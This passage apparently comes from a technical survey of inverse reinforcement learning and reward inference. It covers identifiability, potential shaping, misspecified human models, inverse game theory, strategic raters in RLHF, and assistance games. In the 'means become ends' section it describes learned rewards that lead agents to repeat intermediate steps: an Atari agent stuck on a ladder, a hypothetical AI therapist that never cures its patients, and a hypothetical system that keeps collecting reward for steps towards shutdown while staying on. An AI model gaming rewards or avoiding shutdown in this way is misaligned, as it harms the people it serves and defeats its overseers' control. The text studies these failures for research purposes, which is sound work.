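IRL can also treat a trained AI system as the expert. If a company has tuned a language model with a secret reward model, an auditor could try to infer from the language model's answers what the training rewarded. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first tuned the models with RLHF to avoid toxic language, using their own reward model, so they could compare the inferred reward with a known one.

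They then paired non-toxic outputs from the tuned model with toxic outputs from the original model. They trained a linear function of the language model's internal representation to score the non-toxic outputs higher, with a double penalty for pairs in the wrong order. In a small demonstration with 500 sentences such as "The neighbour is pleasant", the rankings from the recovered and true rewards agreed only moderately, with a Kendall's tau of 0.40 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

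In larger tests, the recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, although the figure in the paper's abstract is "up to 85%". Both slightly outperformed the reward model used in training. That is good for a toxicity filter but may be a problem for an audit, where the recovered reward should reproduce the original reward model's mistakes as well as its successes. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to tune new models, which had similar or better results on toxicity tests.

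The bigger weakness is that the researchers sorted the outputs by toxicity before giving them to the learner. A classifier trained on such pairs would learn to detect toxicity even if the RLHF had also rewarded something else, such as flattery. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have to use unsorted outputs.

An auditor with access to both models' probabilities can infer the rewards more directly. If training has reached the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the formula behind DPO gives the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt, as a multiple of λ. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the auditor would recover the incentives the model learned, which can differ from the ones its developers wrote.

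## Why behaviour alone does not fix the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning usually finds many reward functions that explain a person's behaviour equally well. More data removes only part of this ambiguity, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour. The inferred goal also depends on how the learner models the person, so the same behaviour can support opposite goals under different models.

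### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

If the learner assumes that a person always acts optimally, a reward function that gives every action the same number fits anything she does. Under this reward, all policies have the same return, provided the activity lasts equally long whatever she does, so hers is optimal. If the learner assumes noisy rationality instead, a constant reward predicts an even split between the two roads on the lunch walks, and the learner could reject it after enough walks in the observed proportions.

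Another ambiguity survives even under noisy rationality. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way of changing rewards called *potential shaping*. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Each step gains the discounted potential of the state it reaches and loses the potential of the state it leaves. In the return for a run of T steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel:

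G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential Φ is 0 wherever a run can end, adding it changes the return only by −Φ(s₀). This change is the same for every policy, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

Suppose the woman walks from home past the doughnut shop to the café. Reaching the shop is worth 0 to her, and going on to the café is worth 1. Let Φ be 5 at the shop and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 1:

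| Part of the walk | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to shop | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Shop to café | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Whole walk | 1 | 1 |

A machine that plans with either set of rewards walks to the café. If the road beyond the shop then closes, a machine using the true rewards no longer has any reason to set out. Under the shaped rewards, walking to the shop still earns 5, and the machine no longer receives the −4 that used to follow, so it walks to the shop and stops there.

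Applied in full, the formula would also take away 5 points for ending a walk at the shop, which would cancel the gain. But no walk had ever ended there, so the record gave the learner no reason to include that penalty. (AIRL's separate terms for reward and state value are an attempt to remove a potential of this kind.)

Goals are even harder to infer from behaviour when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the café has a free table half the time. She might value a visit at 2 with a table and 0 without one, or at 0 with a table and 2 without one. Both average 1, so she would take the same walks in either case. If the café expands and always has a table, a visit is worth 2 under the first reward function and 0 under the second.

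Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, build on an earlier proof that only these two kinds of change, alone or combined, leave noisily rational behaviour the same. Neither affects the ranking of policies in the environment where the person acted. With unlimited data and a correct model of the person, a learner can therefore rank every policy in that environment correctly. If it watches someone who never makes a mistake, it can learn which policies are best but not how the others compare. Noisy choices are more informative because how often a person makes each mistake shows how bad she thinks it is.

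A ranking of policies inferred from behaviour may not hold in a different environment. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that none of the standard human models can guarantee even the correct best policy if the effects of actions or the discount factor change, even when the model describes the person perfectly. Changing only the starting point does no harm, because the rewards and the effects of actions stay the same.

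### What different environments can reveal

Watching the same person in several environments can narrow down the possible goals. The woman stays at home when the road beyond the shop is closed, which is evidence against the idea that she gets a reward of 5 for reaching the shop.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out when such evidence is enough in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, and that the person follows the maximum-entropy model. Two reward functions that fit her behaviour in one environment can then differ by h(s) − γ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) h(s′), where h is any function of the state and P₁ gives the probability of each next state. This is potential shaping again, with Φ = −h and an average over the possible next states.

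A second environment, with effects P₂, allows differences of the same form with its own function g. A difference can survive both sets of observations only if, for every state and action:

h(s) − γ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) h(s′) = g(s) − γ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

If this equation holds only when both sides equal the same constant everywhere, the two environments together determine the reward function up to an added constant. Two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough, if the learner knows both.

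The environments have to differ widely. Suppose a city has 1,000 junctions and the second environment changes only where one turn leads. Setting g = h satisfies the equation everywhere except at that turn, so the turn adds only one condition on 1,000 unknown numbers. That leaves at least 998 independent ways to change the rewards, besides adding a constant. The method also requires that the person has the same goals in both environments, and that the learner knows her complete policy and the effects of her actions in each.

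### Two readings of the lunch walks

Even ideal environments would not help a learner with the wrong model of how humans choose. A learner that assumes noisy rationality would conclude that the woman on the ten lunch walks slightly likes doughnuts and slightly dislikes walking, and would treat her three days on the long road as noise.

She may instead want to avoid doughnuts but be unable to resist them at the shop door. On three days she foresees this and takes the long road. On the other seven she trusts herself to resist, and on four of those she gives in.

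Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman developed human models of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They use hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward r at a delay of d steps has a present value of:

r / (1 + kd)

The constant k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose a doughnut gives 4 units of pleasure at once and 6 units of regret one step later, and k = 1. At the door, its value is 4 − 6/2 = 1, so she goes in. At the junction three steps earlier, its value is 4/4 − 6/5 = −0.2, so she would rather not have it. If she can predict what she will do at the door, a detour is worthwhile if the inconvenience is less than 0.2 units. Under ordinary discounting, both terms shrink by the same factor with each step of delay, so she would never change her mind on the way.

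The two readings call for opposite advice. An assistant that thinks she likes doughnuts should send her down the short road and perhaps order her one, but if it thinks she is avoiding temptation, it should suggest the long road. A hundred more walks in the same proportions would fit both readings.

A false belief could also explain someone's behaviour. *Data for IRL*, a forum post summarising a research project, describes someone who takes a long route because she doesn't know about a shortcut. A learner that assumes she knows about it may wrongly infer that something along the long route attracts her. The post also describes a cautious person who chooses a safe option over a risky one with a higher expected value. A learner that ignores this caution concludes that the safe option has the higher expected value.

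### Why simplicity does not settle it

One might hope that a learner with enough data could work out a person's goals and her errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it cannot. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a goal and a way of turning goals into actions. Behaviour tests only the combination, so a learner can keep any goal at all by changing the way of choosing to match. The lunch walks have at least five explanations:

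| How she chooses | What she wants | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| She usually picks what she likes | A doughnut and a short walk | Suggest the short road |
| She gives in at the door and sometimes plans around it | No doughnut | Suggest the long road |
| She always does the best thing | To do exactly what she did each day | Help her repeat it |
| She always does the worst thing | To do anything else | Stop her |
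| She follows habit and ignores her goals | Nothing that her behaviour reveals | No advice follows |

The last three look absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity does not rule them out here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shortest program that reproduces all her behaviour is 1,000 bits long. A complete explanation also reproduces her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than that. Each absurd explanation is that program plus a brief instruction, such as "reward whatever this program does". If the instruction takes 50 bits, the absurd explanation is within about 50 bits of the shortest possible. The true explanation may well be longer, because it also has to specify which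 of her choices are mistakes, and her behaviour alone does not determine that.

Even if a learner found the true explanation of a person's behaviour, another would fit equally well. This second explanation reverses the sign of every reward and assumes that the person seeks the lowest return instead of the highest, so it predicts the same actions. It takes only a few more bits to describe, but a machine that maximised the reversed rewards would do what the person least wants.

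The proof leaves out fixed differences in program length. These depend on the programming language, so a particular language could favour the true explanation. But someone would have to choose that language, and they could not tell from her behaviour which one to choose.

### Three replies

People infer one another's goals every day, but they rely on assumptions to do it, for example that others usually pursue what they want with some success and that regret is a sign of a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They accept that a learner could use them, but claim that observation alone cannot supply them.

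Some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the explanation that she always does the worst thing. It does not show whether she acts from liking or temptation, since she could pursue her goals with some success in either case.

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) explicitly separates the parts of the explanation that the designer imposes as a standard from the parts estimated from behaviour. For the lunch walks, a designer could impose the goal of avoiding doughnuts and estimate how strongly they tempt her, or impose noisy rationality and estimate how much she likes them. The designer still has to choose which assumption to impose.

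Other evidence could favour temptation over liking as the explanation for the woman's choice. She might tell a friend that she is trying to give up doughnuts, or turn down an offer to have one delivered tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers this evidence too, because speaking and refusing are also behaviour, and a sufficiently strange way of choosing could explain them away. The evidence helps only if the learner assumes, for instance, that what people say calmly to friends is usually sincere. This modest assumption is far easier to defend than a complete theory of how she chooses what to eat.

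In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a person's systematic errors can be learned from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, including errors such as short-sightedness, and used it to infer her rewards. In one version, the network first learned from tasks with known rewards. In the other, the researchers had no known rewards and assumed that the person was close to optimal.

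Both versions therefore avoid the impossibility result by adding an assumption. The first also requires errors to carry over between tasks, but how a woman behaves when she has a train to catch may reveal little about how she behaves outside a doughnut shop.

The results were mixed. Learning the errors could give more accurate rewards than assuming the wrong kind of error, but the network only approximated planning, which lost more accuracy than learning the errors gained. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also call the practical difficulties significant. They cite simulations from *Human irrationality* in which wrong models of the human led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

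### Which errors in the human model matter

No human model will ever be exactly right, so a designer needs to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper answers this for learners with unlimited data. The results for a learner that assumes noisy rationality are as follows:

| What the learner gets wrong | Right best policy guaranteed? | Right ranking of all policies guaranteed? |
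|---|---|---|
| The noise level β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most common in every state | Yes | No |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is not always the most common | No | No |
| The discount factor | No | No |
| The effects of actions | No | No |

A wrong β multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Guessing β too high did damage learning in the simulations, but those learners had limited data and could give too much weight to a few odd choices.

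The second row covers many human errors. Suppose someone takes the best of three actions 60% of the time, the second-best 10% and the worst 30%. The learner ranks the worst action above the second-best but still identifies the best one. Temptation falls in the third row. The woman went in on most of the days she reached the shop, so if she really wants to avoid doughnuts, her most common action at the door is the wrong one.

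Skalse and Abate also proved that a learner which assumes people choose perfectly tolerates no error in its model of the human. Assuming some noise is therefore safer, though it does not protect against systematic mistakes.

The last two rows of the table are less obvious. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99, but the woman's is 0.98. The learner cannot distinguish a reward function R from R + 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s). At her real discount factor, only R + 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would be equivalent to R, which leaves a difference of 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 at the shop, this adds 10 points to every arrival there, far more than the 1 point for reaching the café.

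In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Any error in the discount factor or in the effects of actions, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5. A tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce a distance close to 1.

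If one option is worth 0.02 units more than another, a person with β = 1 chooses it 50.5% of the time. If it is worth 0.02 units less, they choose it 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the recorded choice rate can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

These are worst cases. The measure does not account for how strong a preference is, and someone who is nearly indifferent would lose little if a machine reversed her preference. A learner that avoids extreme rewards would also be unlikely to add 1,000 points to the potential of a doughnut shop. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the failures, if the true one is still allowed. They recommend using IRL cautiously, examining the rewards it produces and combining it with other kinds of data.

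### Watching someone who is still learning

Most IRL methods assume that a person's policy stays the same while an observer watches. A new subscriber to a film service may still be finding out what she likes, so her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what an observer can infer from someone who improves over time.

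The first case is a person whose average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as she does by guessing that her latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the upper bound on her own total loss.

An observer who sees only a viewer's choices cannot learn how much she values the alternatives. If she watches thrillers every night, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like all films equally. Her behaviour is optimal in both cases, so no method can reliably tell from her viewing which is true. Knowing only that she chooses thrillers is little help in picking another film for her if the service runs out of them.

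The second kind of person chooses by noisy rationality, using estimates of her own rewards that become accurate over time. Suppose that over 100 evenings she watches 50 thrillers, 30 comedies and 20 documentaries. At β = 1, the observer takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the three logarithms. This gives rewards of 0.48 for thrillers, −0.04 for comedies and −0.44 for documentaries. Her early experiments distort these figures, but those experiments make up a shrinking part of the record.

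Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error then falls towards zero, as long as she keeps choosing every option often enough. If her own estimates improve at a typical rate, the total error over T choices grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average error after 10,000 choices is about a tenth of the average after 100.

The guarantee depends heavily on the human model. She has to learn her true rewards eventually, and the observer has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that perfect noisy rationality is demanding because it requires her to estimate every action's value correctly. Someone who never tries documentaries, or who settles into habits before finding out what she likes, would not meet these conditions.

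### When means become ends

Some small errors in an inferred goal become disastrous when a machine optimises it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, a helpful assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

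Rewarding a step towards a goal might seem harmless, since it encourages a machine to proceed as a person would. Marklund and colleagues show how badly it can turn out, using a problem with three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. An attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε.
- In the intermediate state, the reward is −1. The machine can stay there or move on to the goal.
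- At the goal, the reward is a large number M. The machine then returns to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a machine that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. The worst a machine can do is reach the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1. Always moving on now scores about 1.03 per step, because the machine spends most of its time trying to leave the common state. Staying in the intermediate state scores 5 per step, so the machine stays there and earns the lowest possible true reward. Any learned reward above about 0.99 for that state has the same effect, so an error of 2 points is enough, even though the goal is worth 100.

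Learning from comparisons can cause this error. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by its partial return plus V*, the value of its last state. The standard method assumes they judge by partial return alone. If the clips show single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the method learns V*, up to a constant, instead of the reward. In the example above, a machine that maximises this learned function stays in the intermediate state forever.

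Potential shaping with Φ = V* would also reward progress towards the goal, but it would subtract the same potential when the machine left a promising state. At γ = 1, staying in that state would gain nothing from the potential. The optimal advantage has this form when outcomes are certain, which is why Knox and colleagues found that mistaking the advantage for reward did little harm if the estimates were exact. Using V* as the reward omits the subtraction, so the machine collects the value of being close to the goal again and again.

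Ibarz and colleagues got a similar result in a 2018 experiment on Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave points for reaching the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues expect learned reward functions to cause problems when a goal is hard to reach repeatedly but a step towards it is easy to repeat. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, whose reward function is learned from choices between professional therapists' transcripts. That function might reward short periods in which a patient resists washing her hands. Curing the patient would end the rewards, so the AI could score more by repeating the short exercises and never making them longer. In another example, people want a system to shut down, and it learns a reward for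 steps towards shutting down. It could then keep collecting that reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

Their theorem covers only the three-state problem, and the therapist and the shutdown case are hypothetical. The Atari agent fits the pattern, but the experiment was not designed to test it. Designers can still use the pattern to check whether a machine could score well by stopping just short of the goal.

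## Incentives among several people, and incentives the learner creates

A driver reaches a narrow bridge just after an oncoming car and waits for it to cross. She may be courteous, or she may fear a collision. Both drivers are making choices, and each acts on what she expects the other to do. Single-person inverse reinforcement learning treats the other car as part of the environment, so it is poorly suited to telling courtesy from fear.

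A learner that ignores how people coordinate their choices can badly misjudge their rewards. Suppose that, for a driver at a bridge, crossing at once is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and meeting another car on the bridge is worth −10. Whoever arrives first goes, so she goes half the time, the oncoming car goes the other half, and they never meet. A learner that ignores the order of arrival treats the oncoming car as a random hazard that is there half the time, whether or not she goes. Under noisy rationality, her even split between going and waiting means that both are worth the same to her. If c is the value of meeting a car, then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × c = 0, so the learner infers that c is −1, a tenth of its true size.

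### Nash and correlated equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the players choose independently and none could do better by changing only her own choice. The bridge game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always waits, with the roles reversed between the two. In the third, each driver goes at random with probability 1/11, so both wait 83% of the time and they meet on the bridge about once in 121 encounters.

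A *correlated equilibrium* lets a shared signal coordinate the players. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, compare the signal to a traffic light, which picks a combination of actions and shows each player only her own part. The play is an equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. At the bridge, the order of arrival does the work of the light. In symbols, for every player and every pair of actions a and a′:

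Σ p(a, b) [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over the other players' actions b, p(a, b) is the frequency of each combination of actions, and u is the player's payoff. Ordinary game theory derives p from u, but in *inverse game theory* we observe p and look for payoffs u that would make it an equilibrium.

### Finding payoffs that fit

Once p is known, each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown payoffs. The difficulty is the number of payoffs, since 20 drivers with three routes each can choose about 3.5 billion combinations of routes. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, showed that the problem is manageable for most games researchers study, because a few parameters determine the payoffs. In a traffic game, for example, a driver's delay depends only on how many cars use each road on her route.

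If the learner knows this structure, linear programming finds suitable payoffs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Observations from days with different road closures add inequalities to the linear program. If the learner must also work out the structure, such as which players affect one another, the problem is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

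As with one person, payoffs of zero fit any behaviour. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude them by requiring each player's parameters to add up to 1, but many other solutions usually remain. At the bridge, the observed play imposes only two conditions on each driver. When the other car goes, waiting must be at least as good as going, and when the other car waits, going must be at least as good as waiting. Both of these payoff tables meet them:

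| Her action | Other driver's action | Her payoff if she fears a collision | Her payoff if she is courteous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Wait | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | Go | 0 | 2 |
| Go | Go | −10 | 1 |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 |

The courteous driver doesn't mind squeezing past another car, but she likes letting people through. If both drivers have the same payoff table, "whoever arrives first goes" is an equilibrium under either table, so observing more crossings of this kind would not show which table is right.

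### Predicting play without settling on one table

Waugh and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for predictions that make sense under every possible set of payoffs. They measure how far play is from equilibrium by *regret*, the average amount a player would have gained by following a different rule, such as "wait whenever you would have gone".

Suppose that in 100 encounters both cars go 10 times, and in the other 90 the two drivers take equal turns. If a driver who fears a collision had waited every time she went, she would have lost 1 point in each of 45 encounters and saved 10 points in each of the 10 where both cars went. Her regret is (100 − 45)/100 = 0.55 per encounter, so this is not an exact equilibrium. People often fall short of equilibrium in this way, and a method that required an exact one would have to reject the fear of a collision as an explanation.

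Waugh and colleagues instead require that the predicted play be no worse than the observed play:

R(predicted, w) ≤ R(observed, w) for every w

R is the largest regret of any player under any change of rule, and w lists the weights on features of the outcome, such as delay or damage. There are infinitely many possible weights, but the requirement is equivalent to a finite set of linear constraints. For each change of rule, the predicted regret, broken down by feature, must be a weighted average of the regrets in the observed play. Among the predictions that satisfy these constraints, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, as maximum-entropy IRL does for one person.

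The method can also predict play in a new game with the same features. This requires the further assumption that if people played the old game well under some payoffs, they will also play the new one well under those payoffs.

### The incentre method

Sometimes a designer needs a single set of payoffs. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inverse Game Theory*, choose the *incentre*, the point furthest from the boundary of the region of parameters that fit the data. If the data show only that two unknown weights are both positive, the incentre makes them equal. Each observation forms part of the boundary, so the incentre is the least likely point to stop fitting if the observations are slightly wrong. When no parameters fit exactly, they choose those that violate the equilibrium conditions least.

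Cui and colleagues tested the method on simulated markets with known payoffs. In one, two firms set prices, and in the other, three firms chose how much to produce. Each test used 50 random sets of parameters, with 500 equilibria for training and 500 for testing. These are the average errors of their best version and of the best rival method:

| Market | Error in parameters, incentre | Error in parameters, best rival | Error in predicted play, incentre |
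|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms setting prices | 0.66 | 0.98 | 2.69 |
| Three firms setting quantities | 0.56 | 1.09 | 1.25 |

For quantities, the best rival method's error in predicted play was 3.20. The best version of the incentre method also used prior knowledge about the shape of the payoffs, but a version without it still beat the rivals. On a 76-link model of the Sioux Falls road network, the rival methods were too slow to run, so the incentre method was compared only with random guessing.

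The remaining errors are large. If the parameters are scaled to length 1, an error of 0.66 puts the estimate about 39 degrees away from the true direction, even though the firms played exact equilibria and the learner knew the form of their payoffs. The test markets also had the same rules as the training markets.

### Using inferred payoffs to change the rules

Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest that designers could adapt a market's rules to its users' inferred payoffs, for example to raise profits. For each possible rule, a designer would add the fines or payments to the inferred payoffs and compute the new equilibrium, then pick the rule with the best outcome.

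Suppose a council widens the bridge so that two cars can pass safely, but still wants one car at a time because people also walk across. If drivers used to wait out of fear, going when another car is coming is now worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, so both drivers will go unless the council sets a fine of more than 1. If they used to wait out of courtesy, waiting is still worth 2 and going 1, so no fine is needed. A council that wrongly assumes courtesy will set no fine, and both drivers will go every time two cars meet.

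As with one person's rewards, an error that was harmless under the old rules can matter under new ones. The risk grows if the designer searches through many possible rules, since the rule with the best predicted outcome may rank first because of an error. This is another form of over-optimisation. Trying the new rule on one bridge first would provide some of the missing evidence.

### Users who shape their recommendations

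A system that learns from people's choices also changes their incentives, because each choice affects what they will see later. Suppose a woman would enjoy a cat video worth 1 to her, but expects that watching it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos instead of a mix worth 2 each. If she skips it, she gives up 1 now and gains 10 later, so a learner that interprets the skip as dislike will be wrong.

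In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave like this. They recruited 750 people to use a music player for two five-minute sessions and analysed the results of 657. They told half the participants that their behaviour would determine personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The player actually picked every song at random, so differences between the groups could not come from the music.

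Participants who expected personal recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs per session, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster. Participants told that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered.

Some participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But the instructions about listening time reduced likes by 3.0 compared with no instructions, even though they did not mention likes. Other results fit the theory less well. People who were told that listening time mattered did not vary it significantly more from song to song. Expecting personal recommendations also did not strengthen the effect of the instructions, although it should have if people were carefully planning what to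 reveal.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to algorithms in daily life. Some ignore things they like so that they won't see too much of them, browse in private mode, or keep separate accounts for different moods. Cen and colleagues conclude that behaviour recorded under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another. The experiment does not show whether these tactics lead to better recommendations.

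### Why a rater can gain by exaggerating

A user who shapes her own recommendations mostly wants the system to serve her well. Similarly, someone may act in order to teach a helper. But when one system serves many people, a user may gain at the others' expense by misleading it.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, which we adapt here to a chatbot's answers. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both, and answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. The system estimates each rater's reward function and picks the answer with the highest total reward. If both raters are honest, A wins by 1 to ¾, and the first rater gets ½. If she pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A appears to be worth 0 to her, so its total falls to ½ and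 B wins. She then gets ¾, and the other rater gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one rater who misreports her preferences can destroy almost all of the benefit to everyone else.

When a reward model pools several people's judgements, raters can gain by sounding more certain than they are. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a chatbot trained on pooled comparisons can have the same average effect on each person as picking a rater at random for every question and copying her choice. This holds if users' questions resemble those in training and the chatbot keeps the probabilities it has learned.

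In the earlier two-answer example, 60% of users preferred A by 2 units and 40% preferred B by 10. Such a chatbot would give A 53% of the time, or 60% if the larger group always picked A. Each member of that group would then gain 0.14 units on average, but the average across all users would fall by 0.2. The larger group's occasional choices of B had shown that its preference was weak, and always picking A would hide this.

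Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that if everyone chooses without error, nobody can gain by lying to this kind of chatbot. This no longer holds if further training makes the chatbot always give the highest-scoring answer. In the earlier example with three answers, 60% of people ranked them A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, and B won the Borda count with 0.7 to A's 0.6. If the larger group pretends to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this incentive to lie among the unsolved problems of alignment and suggests voting rules that are harder to manipulate.

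### What resistance to misreporting costs

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a better result for herself by answering dishonestly, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable total benefit, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a theorem about voting: with three or more possible winners, the only strategyproof rules let one voter decide. Rules that use chance can do little more than pick the deciding voter, or a pair of candidates, at random.

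Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, which they value at 1 and the other raters value at almost nothing. All ten also value a compromise answer at 0.99. The compromise has a total value of 9.9, while a rule that picks one rater and selects her favourite gives a total of only about 1. A rule that selects compromises would do better, but raters could then gain by pretending to dislike the compromise.

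Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under an extra assumption. It works as follows:

1. It estimates each rater's weight on every feature of an answer, along with a range of uncertainty.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights.
3. It picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges.

The median limits what exaggeration can achieve. If five raters' weights on brevity are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the median is 1 and the average is 0.6. If the last rater claims a weight of 100, the average jumps to 20 but the median stays at 1. The extra assumption is that the system can adjust every feature independently, for example by making an answer briefer without making it colder. The system cannot do this with the two answers in the brevity and warmth example.

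The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from each rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the possible gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a bound showing that the policy approaches the best one as both raters and comparisons increase. But this bound relies on the median being close to the average, which fails when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the two-answer example, the median favours A by 2 units however many raters there are, while the average favours B by 2.8.

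Picking a rater at random has the same weakness. It is strategyproof, but in the two-answer example it chooses A 60% of the time, for an average benefit of 2.3 units. Tossing a coin would average 2.6, and always choosing B would average 4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss of benefit has no upper limit in the worst case. They also calculated the loss for four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found that it was limited. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which option was better but differed in how strongly they felt.

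In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, random picking, ordinary RLHF and maximising the average benefit each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a minimum benefit for each person, though this lowers the average. The minimum depends on how strongly people say they feel, so they could gain by exaggerating the harm to themselves.

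Paying raters can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction schemes, which can reward honest opinions even when nobody knows the right answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to give honest workers more influence or pay over time than dishonest ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. A payment would also have to outweigh what a rater could gain by steering the system, which may be a lot if millions of people use it.

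## Learning the goal while helping: assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. The machine works only for her, so the better it understands her goal, the better it can serve her. This gives her a reason to be accurate, whereas a rater who shares a chatbot with many other people can gain by exaggerating.

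### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game with a reward of the form:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's action, and θ is her goal. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes her actions. Both players try to maximise the same expected return.

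Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in running IRL and then acting on the result. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring her coffee. Making her reward the robot's fixed objective easily solves this. Second, and harder to fix, IRL treats the person as an expert working alone and the robot as a passive observer. A person making coffee as fast as possible won't show the robot where she keeps the spare beans, and a robot that only watches can't ask what a button does.

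Learning a reward function first and optimising it afterwards also makes uncertainty useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if no more evidence can arrive, the machine's best plan is to maximise the average reward over the possible goals, exactly as if it knew that average to be the person's goal. Uncertainty changes its behaviour only if it can still learn more, for example by asking.

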